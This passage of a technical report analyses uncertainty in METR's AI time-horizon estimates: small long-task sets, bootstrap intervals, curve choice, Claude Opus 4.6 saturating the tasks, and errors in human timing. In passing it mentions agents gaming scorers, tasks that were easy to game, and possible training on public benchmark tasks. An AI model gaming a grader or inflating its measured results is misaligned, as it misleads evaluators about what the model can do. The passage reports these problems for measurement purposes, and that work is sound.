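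*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on real results from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, a 95% interval that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

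Real programming tasks from the same project were much less alike. SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software projects, and differences between projects explained only about 3% of the variance in results for a typical agent. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random. METR groups tasks by similarity, so its families are probably closer to templates than software projects are, but how much this reduces the effective number of long tasks depends on families that contain very few of them.

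A common remedy is to resample whole families of related tasks when computing the confidence interval, but this works badly with few families. In Qiu's trials on SWE-bench Verified, 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 91% of the time with eight projects, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one project they never did, because a sample from a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

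Qiu instead estimated the correlation within projects from other agents' results on the same test and used it to widen the ordinary interval. This brought coverage back to 94% or 95%. An evaluator with only a few long task families could try this with a correlation estimated from shorter tasks, but long tasks may not resemble one another as much as shorter ones do.

### Intervals for very small sets

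The rule of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. With five tasks, the approximation can give absurd answers. The table shows 95% intervals for an agent that attempts each of five independent tasks once.

| Method | Passes 4 of 5 | Passes 5 of 5 |
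|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 45% to 115% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson interval | 38% to 96% | 57% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 36% to 96% | 54% to 99.6% |

The normal approximation fails because it estimates the spread from the observed success rate. Five passes and no failures show no variation, so the estimated error is zero. The Wilson interval instead includes every true success rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. The Bayesian interval starts with all success rates from 0 to 100% equally plausible, then updates on the passes and failures.

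Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested methods for computing confidence intervals on 80,000 simulated sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The normal approximation and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the observed results, both gave intervals that were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every set size.

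In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues where questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage. In paired comparisons on small sets, every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below the right level. The simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because they drew success rates from the same uniform distribution that those methods assume. When the team used other distributions, Bayesian coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

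Miller, by contrast, recommends the normal approximation and considers the bootstrap unnecessary in most cases. They disagree mostly because Miller has tests with many questions in mind. Sets of long tasks are well within the small sizes that worry Bowyer and colleagues. The ±15 points for 31 tasks is therefore a reasonable guide for planning, but the same formula is not suitable for reporting the result on five tasks.

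The Wilson interval assumes that passes and failures are independent, so an evaluator can't use it on 30 results that come from running five tasks six times each. Those results would need a model with a separate success probability for each task, like the one Bowyer and colleagues used for grouped questions.

### Why the upper bound runs away

The longest tasks in a set also limit how long a horizon an evaluator can measure. Suppose those tasks take people 16 hours and the slope is 0.6. METR's curve then converts the success rate on them into the following horizons.

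| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 8 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 31 hours |
| 70% | 66 hours |
| 80% | 161 hours |
| 90% | 623 hours |

Above 50%, each extra ten points of success multiplies the horizon by a larger factor than the previous ten. If an agent passes 70% of its runs on 14 such tasks, with six runs each, the margin of error on its success rate is about ±20 points. At the lower end, 50%, the horizon is 16 hours, a quarter of the horizon estimated from the 70% rate. At the upper end, 90%, it is 623 hours, which is over 15 working weeks and more than nine times the estimate. If the agent passes every run, the best-fitting horizon is infinite.

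Uncertainty about the slope makes this worse. A 70% success rate at 16 hours implies a horizon of 46 hours if the slope is 0.8 and 133 hours if it is 0.4. Both curves may fit the results reasonably well, because they differ most at lengths where the set has no tasks.

Failures on longer tasks would resolve much of this uncertainty. An agent with a 66-hour horizon would pass about 37% of 161-hour tasks, and one with a 623-hour horizon would pass about 69%. At 16 hours, their pass rates would differ by only 20 percentage points. The interval that Cotra cites for Claude Opus 4.6 is lopsided, as expected. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate.

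More tasks of 8 to 16 hours would raise the lower bound of such an interval by making it clearer that the agent can do them. Lowering the upper bound requires tasks that the agent usually fails.

### What a 99% horizon would take

Kwa estimates in a note for METR that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, which is more than the 228 tasks in all of TH1.1.

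An agent with a true success rate of 99% would pass 300 independent tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so showing that an agent's rate is above 99% takes at least about 300 tasks, even if it passes them all. If the agent failed three of the 300, its measured rate would be 99%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 97.1% to 99.8%.

Task diversity matters because the failures are rare. If the agent fails at one kind of task in 100, a test with 300 variations on a few familiar tasks might not include that kind. The agent would then look more reliable in testing than it is in use.

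Kwa also requires that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be broken, unfair or wrongly scored. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 98% at every length, and METR would have to give every model a 99% horizon of zero.

Keeping a task set free of faults is demanding. When METR updated TH1 to TH1.1, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks (9%) and revised 53 others. Some revisions changed only the human time, but most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, tasks that were easy to game or scoring errors. A fault rate of a few per cent barely changes a 50% horizon, which is one reason to prefer that measure, even though 50% reliability is too low for most uses.

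### The criticism that 14 tasks drove the results

METR's chart of horizons over time became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. It drew criticism for its small number of long tasks well before agents reached multi-day work. *How to game the METR plot*, an online post from December 2025, noted that the leading models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. It argued that forecasts of AI progress, research priorities and perhaps investment decisions depended on those 14 tasks.

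The criticism concerns these 14 shorter tasks. TH1 also contained a separate group of 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the matching numbers are a coincidence.

In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the model's failure on all of them pulled the curve down. The post suggests that this result reflected Anthropic's caution about training models in cybersecurity more than any general limit at two hours, but it offers no direct evidence.

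The variance formula supports the concern about small numbers of tasks. One extra pass among 14 tasks raises the success rate by seven percentage points. If those tasks were the only evidence, that pass would raise the horizon of an agent with a slope of 0.8 by about 40%, and two extra passes would double it. The effect is smaller in METR's fit because the other tasks also constrain the curve.

METR's staff largely accepted the point about the number of tasks. One of the 2025 paper's authors replied under the post that the limited number and range of tasks was "definitely near the top of the list" of reasons people misread time horizons. Kwa explained in a note that METR had put quality ahead of quantity, and that building and timing tasks was very expensive. Kwa added that the size of the set "was originally fine but is now becoming a problem", because METR lacked tasks longer than two hours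 for future models.

Commenters disagreed with the post's further suggestion that the logistic curve itself produces the steady exponential trend. A METR employee, speaking personally, replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length. The intervals became somewhat wider because much shorter and longer tasks no longer contributed, but the trend stayed much the same.

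How much the criticism matters depends on the claim being made. In METR's original trend, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. That is roughly ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000, so a two- or threefold error in any one model's horizon hardly changes the trend. Kwa defends the paper on these grounds, saying that the slope of the long-run trend is more important than any model's exact horizon.

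The same error invalidates claims about a few months of progress, or about which of two new models is ahead. The recent trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the new figure lay within the old one's confidence interval.

The post's title refers to a different problem, which a larger sample would not fix. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and many involved cybersecurity contests or machine learning, where AI companies were already working to improve their models. A company could raise its models' measured horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. Kwa concedes much of this, saying that companies can train models on anything a program can grade, so a test must be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world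 performance. A confidence interval doesn't account for this error because it only reflects how the result might vary with another selection of the same kinds of tasks.

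## Published confidence intervals and what they leave out

METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval reflects chance variation in which tasks METR had and how each run turned out. It doesn't account for METR's choice of curve, errors in the human completion times or wrongly graded runs. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same results give horizons from less than 6 hours to about 12.

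### How METR calculates an interval

METR fits each agent's curve separately, choosing the horizon h and the slope β to maximise

Σ w × [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the share of the agent's runs that passed the task, p is the success probability the curve gives for a task of that length, and w is the task's weight, which is one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. This weighting is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. Under METR's rule, the largest family, with 20 tasks, has √20 (about 4.5) times the influence of a task in a family of its own. It would have 20 times the influence without weights, and the same influence if every family had equal weight. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry found that dropping the weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

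METR then estimates the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which uses the existing results to imitate drawing a new set of tasks. For TH1.1, with its 79 families, one round works like this:

1. Draw 79 families at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it. Some families come up more than once, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Redraw the tasks within each of those families in the same way.
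3. Redraw the runs of each of those tasks.
4. Recalculate the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon.

METR repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the recorded horizons as the interval. Drawing whole families keeps similar tasks together, so the interval accounts for the overlap between them.

The procedure also explains how the upper bound can be so high. Suppose an agent's only failures on the longest tasks come from three of the 79 families. About 4.7% of rounds include none of those three, because (76/79)^79 is 0.047. In those rounds the agent passes nearly every long task, so the fitted horizon is very large. The interval cuts off only the highest 2.5% of rounds, so its upper end falls among the rounds without these failures.

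A second measurement on the same tasks should be much closer to the first than this interval suggests. METR made such a comparison when it moved its tests to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for evaluating AI systems. On the TH1 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes with the old software and 270 minutes with the new, although both intervals ran from less than 2 hours to more than 20.

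Other models changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 to 164 minutes, while GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with the old program. The bootstrap can't detect this effect because it only resamples runs made with one program. The effect seems small on TH1.1, where three models had almost the same horizons with either program.

The bootstrap also doesn't account for errors in the human times or the grading, because every round repeats them. METR's fit treats each human time as exact, though 29% of those in TH1.1 are estimates and even the measured times vary widely between people. If reviewers miss a run in which the agent gamed the scorer, that run counts as a pass in every round that includes it.

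### What more long tasks achieved

TH1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the new set. The table gives the horizons of five of these models in minutes, with 95% intervals. All the figures predate a correction that METR made to its curve fitting in March 2026.

| Agent | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) |
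| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

For Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The other intervals changed much less, and GPT-5's upper bound rose slightly, from 2.0 to 2.2 times its estimate. The new long tasks mainly narrowed the interval for the agent that had been closest to the top of the old set. The benefit was short-lived, because within weeks METR had a result for Opus 4.6 with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate.

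METR notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 is an exception, since its new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below the old lower bound of 4.0 minutes. This is more surprising because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1, some of them in revised form.

METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, partly because it had no rigid rules for selecting tasks. The bootstrap does not account for any such difference.

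### Claude Opus 4.6 at the top of the task set

Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of saturation in METR's published results. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks in METR's task set that take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five. No task in the set was longer than 30 hours.

With so few failures, a single task can change the result a great deal. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR, who thought that adding or removing one task could have moved the horizon estimate from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure appears to predate the March correction. By the same reasoning, a faulty scorer on one long task could change the estimate by several hours, and the published interval would not reflect the error.

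The same problem is more extreme for the much shorter horizon in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which examines how well an OpenAI model answers questions without first writing out its reasoning. The fitted horizon on short-answer tasks was 150 minutes, but there were few long tasks to limit the estimate. The analysis then added ten hypothetical sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail them all. The horizon dropped to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. That interval looks reasonably narrow, but it depends on the assumed failures.

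### Why failures on one-minute tasks raise the horizon

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would fall if it did better on easy tasks, which is the opposite of what one would expect. When Barry changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

The cause is the large effect that rare failures on short tasks have on METR's fitted curve. Suppose two curves have the same 12-hour horizon, but one has a slope of 0.6 and the other a slope of 0.9. On a one-minute task, the agent's chance of failing is 1.9% under the flatter curve and 0.27% under the steeper one. A failure is therefore seven times as likely under the flatter curve, while a success is less than 2% more likely under the steeper one. In the sum that METR maximises, it takes 119 successes on such tasks to offset one failure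 when comparing these two curves. Agents do occasionally fail trivial tasks, and those failures lower the fitted slope.

A lower slope raises the 50% horizon of an agent near the top of the set, because the curve still has to fit the agent's results on tasks of a few hours. Suppose an agent passes 66% of four-hour tasks. A curve through that point falls to 50% at 8.3 hours if its slope is 0.9, and at 12 hours if its slope is 0.6. Results on tasks of several days would show which curve was right, but TH1.1 has none. Barry found that the change to the short tasks substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the agent closest to the top.

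An April 2026 critique, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, gives success rates that fit this explanation. Opus 4.6 passed 98% of runs on the 82 tasks lasting up to four minutes and 94% on tasks lasting 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. The results on the shortest tasks help to set the slope in METR's fit, although the critique argues that they add almost no information about the horizon. Its argument would be reasonable with a more flexible curve. With a slope of 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon, METR's curve predicts success rates of 81% to 91% on tasks lasting 16 minutes to 1.1 hours, below the 94% that Opus 4.6 achieved. The comparison is rough because METR's fit also weights tasks by family.

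An unrelated mistake had made METR's curves flatter still. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The second term is a penalty on steep slopes, a form of what statisticians call regularization. Such penalties can keep estimates from becoming extreme, but Barry saw no good reason to pull the slope towards zero. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The earlier bootstrap intervals could not have warned readers about the mistake, because every round used the same faulty fit.

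### Other curves and other selections of tasks

There is no theoretical reason to prefer the logistic curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* calls it "a convenient functional form" and says it does not explain why models fail harder problems. Barry therefore refitted the data with eleven alternatives. One capped the probability of success at 99.5%, because research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Another averaged the success rates on tasks within a factor of two in length, without using a formula.

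For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Other agents' horizons generally varied less. For recent models, the alternative methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

Leaving out public tasks makes a similar difference. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, about 15%, and asked that nobody train AI models on them. Excluding these tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it reduces the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

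Almost the whole drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five machine learning research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Training on the public tasks could produce such a jump, but Anthropic told METR it had not done this, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised information about RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 also does particularly well at other tasks that involve optimising something. Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

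The two choices can be combined. Barry reports horizons for four kinds of curve after a rough adjustment for errors in the human times. Undoing that adjustment gives these approximate 50% horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours |
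| Logistic, with one slope for all agents | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours |

The curve with a shared slope was the best at predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Barry's explanation is that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds noise that outweighs the error it removes. Combined with the private tasks, the shared-slope curve gives a horizon less than half as long as the published one.

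All eight figures lie within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Barry considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, and the interval includes it. But the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, while nearly all the alternative analyses lower the estimate. Allowing for errors in the human times would probably lower it further, though Barry considers the amount very uncertain.

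### One difficulty curve for every agent

Barry's more flexible curves predicted left-out families no better than the simple ones. Drew Nguyen and Fithian think this was because Barry fitted a separate flexible curve to each agent. They fitted one for all 26 AI systems in their data:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is a system's ability, and β and f are the same for every system. The function f converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty. It is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but can't turn downwards. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line, whereas the spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

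In a second model, Nguyen and Fithian also gave each task its own difficulty, which depends on the task's length, an effect shared by its family, and a remainder specific to the task. The model allows for the tendency of repeated runs to agree.

To test both models, they split the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Two scores measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the results, and two graded the 50% and 80% horizons directly. With three ways of weighting the tasks, the four scores gave 12 comparisons. Both models did better on all 12 than a logistic curve with a shared slope, which in turn beat METR's standard curve on 11.

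Most of the improvement came from six older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to distinguish from chance. For some of the six, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval, so the error from the shape of the curve was larger than the interval covered. Small changes in ability shift the horizon a lot in the flat region, which may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes when METR changed its task set.

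The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the spline doesn't determine how long Opus 4.6's horizon is. Nguyen and Fithian unexpectedly found that their ability scores, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own model's horizons did. METR's figures may therefore be a good guide to how far apart two systems are in ability, even where they are a poor guide to the length of task each can do.

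This matters for multi-day tasks because the straight line has no support beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could become unusually flat or steep there, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty barely rose between 30 and 300 hours, a small improvement could take an agent's horizon from 30 hours to 300, and METR's chart would show a tenfold jump. If difficulty rose very steeply, a large improvement would barely change the horizon. With longer tasks in the set, plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time would reveal either case, but checks based on a straight line would not.

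Cotra gives one reason to expect flattening. A month-long software project can often be divided into parts for different people, so an agent that can do each part may be able to do most of the project. Cotra doubts this will work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

### Errors that all agents share

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complains that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though Sonnet was obviously more capable. A METR researcher posting as LawrenceC replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the task set, so differences between models are "generally significant".

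METR calculates the confidence interval for each agent's time horizon independently, but the agents attempt the same tasks, so their horizons can share errors. If the long tasks in the set are unusually easy for AI agents, for example, all the horizons will be too high. Shared errors reduce the uncertainty in the ratio between two horizons. Suppose each horizon has a margin of error of a factor of 2 in either direction. The ratio would have a margin of a factor of 2.7 if the errors were independent, but about 1.55 if they had a correlation of 0.8.

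The published intervals don't show this correlation. To estimate the uncertainty in the ratio of two agents' horizons, an analyst would have to resample families and tasks in each bootstrap round, use the same sample for both agents, and record the ratio. METR publishes the results needed to do this.

LawrenceC is probably right about models released a year or more apart, but consecutive models are harder to separate. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours is about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's. If we treat their intervals as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, which is only roughly true, their errors would need a correlation of about 0.75 for that difference to be significant at the 5% level. The actual correlation seems to be lower, because Kwa says the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those for single models. When two models have equally large errors, a correlation of 0.5 makes the error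 bar for their comparison the same size as the error bar for each model, so "a bit smaller" implies a correlation only a little above 0.5.

Shared errors also affect trends less than levels. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down but doesn't change the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, included the uncertainty in human times that METR's fit ignores. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

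An error that depends on task length doesn't cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler gives an example that can't be checked with METR's public data. If METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the measured growth would be too slow.

The move to TH1.1 lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. As a result, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The choice of tasks therefore changed the recent trend more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments to the human times did.

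How much an error in one model's horizon changes the doubling time also depends on the length of the period. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.4 months if Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours, and 4.1 months if it were 24 hours.

The same error has a far larger effect over the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An increase from 5 hours to 12 implies a doubling time of two months, but an increase from 5 hours to 6 implies more than nine months. Lee therefore concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

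### How to report an interval

A report of a time horizon should state which sources of uncertainty its interval includes. METR's intervals include the selection of tasks and chance variation between runs. The report should also give the length of the longest task, the number of families of long tasks, and how many of those families the agent failed. These figures let a reader judge whether failures on long tasks limit the upper bound or whether the bound depends mainly on the assumed curve.

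If the upper bound depends mainly on the fitted curve, the lower bound is more useful. A METR researcher wrote that Opus 4.6's true horizon was too high for METR to measure accurately with TH1.1. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that METR's chart cut off the top of the Opus 4.6 interval, which hid how much higher the horizon could be. If a chart has no room for an upper bound, an arrow and a note can show that the interval continues.

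The report should repeat the calculation for other defensible curves and selections of tasks, and give an interval for each, not just a central estimate. The lower bound of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 applies to METR's curve and the full task set, and an interval around the 5.8-hour estimate would probably extend below that. METR has begun to publish more of this information. Its November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, has a section on robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

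A claim that one agent has a longer horizon than another needs its own confidence interval, calculated from the tasks that both attempted. A claim about a trend should include the doubling time under more than one task set and the dates of the first and last models.

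## Timing skilled people on long tasks

If every task took people half as long as METR believed, every agent's time horizon would also be half as long. The human times used in the 2025 paper come from more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Only six of the tasks with measured times were rated at eight hours or more.

### How METR recruited, paid and timed people

TH1 combined three collections of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours, RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research tasks, and SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 tiny steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

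Most of the people METR hired for the longer tasks had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST they worked in the same computing environment as the agents and tried to reach a target score. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating. It paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than others, and it discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

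Kwa and colleagues count 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, of which 286 (51%) succeeded. Their appendix gives the same 286 successes out of about 460 attempts (62%) on HCAST alone. For 21 HCAST tasks, METR had no successful attempt it could use, so it estimated the completion time from similar tasks or from trial runs that didn't follow the usual rules.

RE-Bench drew on the same pool of people but gave each person eight hours to get the best score they could, with no target to reach. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, who built RE-Bench, collected 71 attempts from 61 people. For the time-horizon paper, METR rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. With a fixed time, an evaluator knows the cost in advance and doesn't have to decide how to handle people who never finish. But METR chose the eight-hour limit,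 so the rating doesn't measure how long people would take to reach a particular result.

METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known, such as how to forward a network port. So part of the time recorded for a short task is overhead. A few minutes of reading matters less on a task that takes several days.

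### Which attempts count

METR averages successful times with the geometric mean because completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. A person is about as likely to take twice the typical time as half of it, and a few people take far longer. If four people finish a task in 4, 5, 6 and 30 hours, the slow attempt raises the ordinary average to 11.25 hours, while the geometric mean is 7.7. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better.

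The average time taken by people who can do a task does not reflect how rare those people are. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), host Daniel Filan gave the example of a separable differential equation. Someone who knows the method may solve it as quickly as most people multiply two two-digit numbers by hand. The equation seems harder, but both tasks would get about the same human time. David Rein of METR, who led the work on HCAST, replied that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. AI models already answer science and mathematics questions that very few people can answer, yet often fail at ordinary jobs with many steps, and METR wanted a measure that would show this weakness.

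Failed attempts are a more serious problem. METR leaves them out partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others seem to have got bored or had to stop for something else. METR's payment scheme added to these failures because someone stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task.

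METR's formula for agents would give people a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low for the same reasons.

Some people fail because a task is long and hard, and leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. Suppose three people finish a task in 4, 6 and 9 hours, and two more give up after 8 hours. METR would rate the task at 6 hours, the geometric mean of the three successes. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before they know every patient's outcome, would treat the two failures as evidence that the task can take more than 8 hours. Assuming a typical spread in people's times, that raises the estimate to about 8.8 hours.

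If the same two people had given up after one hour, the estimate would rise only to about 6.1 hours, so the method gives little weight to people who lose interest early. It assumes that people who stop would have needed no longer than others who had worked for the same time without finishing, but those who give up probably have the most work left. Rein told AXRP that METR would need more people per task to use failures effectively.

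### Why longer tasks are harder to time

People succeeded less than half the time on many of METR's longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in the times for those tasks and think they may be too short. A limit on paid hours also makes the measured times too short. Suppose half of all qualified people could finish a task within 12 hours. If everyone stops after eight, only about 30% will finish, and the task will be recorded at the geometric mean of their times, about 4.9 hours, instead of 12.

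The longer a task is, the fewer people can finish it. A commenter under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that only very good programmers can complete tasks above about eight hours, which compresses the times at the top of the scale. If only the fastest people finish, a task that would take most professionals three weeks might be rated at one week. METR could hire more skilled people for its hardest tasks, but then its times for long and short tasks would come from people of different skill levels.

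Even on small jobs, the time a task takes depends heavily on who does it. One issue from METR's own code took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on it and produced work that still needed changes. Kwa writes in a January 2026 note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would also be faster than the people METR hired. Kwa regards the skill level as a judgement call and considers consistency more important, but consistency is hard to maintain if the usual people can't finish the new tasks.

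When a task takes several days, evaluators also have to decide which hours to count. They can count only active hours, but people may think about the problem overnight or read about it without recording the time, then spend the next morning working out where they had got to. An agent that works without breaks gets no unrecorded thinking time and loses no time restarting. Checking for cheating becomes a large job too, because five attempts at a 40-hour task produce up to 200 hours of recordings.

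For these reasons, METR has mostly estimated the times of its longest tasks. It had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1, and for 5 of the 31 in TH1.1.

Even those five measurements may not be completion times. TH1.1 contains five RE-Bench tasks. The appendix to the 2025 paper lists six RE-Bench tasks at eight hours, and TH1 also has six measured long tasks. If the measured long tasks are the RE-Bench ones, METR had no measured completion time for any task of eight hours or more.

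### People who work with AI

METR forbade some AI tools on HCAST but let people use AI on RE-Bench. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a collection of unusual machine learning problems, argues that AI help makes people faster and so lowers METR's horizons. On RE-Bench, people have a fixed eight hours, so AI help raises their scores instead. This raises the score an agent must reach to pass, which also lowers the horizon. The AI help available in 2024 was weak by current standards, so the bias in the existing results is probably modest.

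If evaluators let people use AI, the measured length of a task would depend on the month in which they did it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

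Banning AI keeps the standard of comparison fixed but makes it harder to recruit people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many more developers were declining to join METR's productivity research because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who still agree may not be typical of the profession, and those who have relied on AI for a year or more may have become slower without it. The team also found its time records unreliable for people who run several agents at once. An evaluator who allows AI on a week-long task would also struggle to tell how much of the week was human work.

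### How much the times vary

In the March 2026 note for METR, Barry measured the error in the human times. Barry compared successful attempts at the same task to find how much one person's time varies. To find the error in estimates, Barry used tasks whose length someone had estimated before anyone was timed completing them.

About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true time, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. In Barry's model, the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its centre, so the exact factors are

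one attempt: e^(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7

one estimate: e^(1.28 × 1.05) = 3.8

With n successful attempts, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.78/√n. With four attempts, it halves to 0.39, and the factor becomes e^(1.28 × 0.39), or 1.65.

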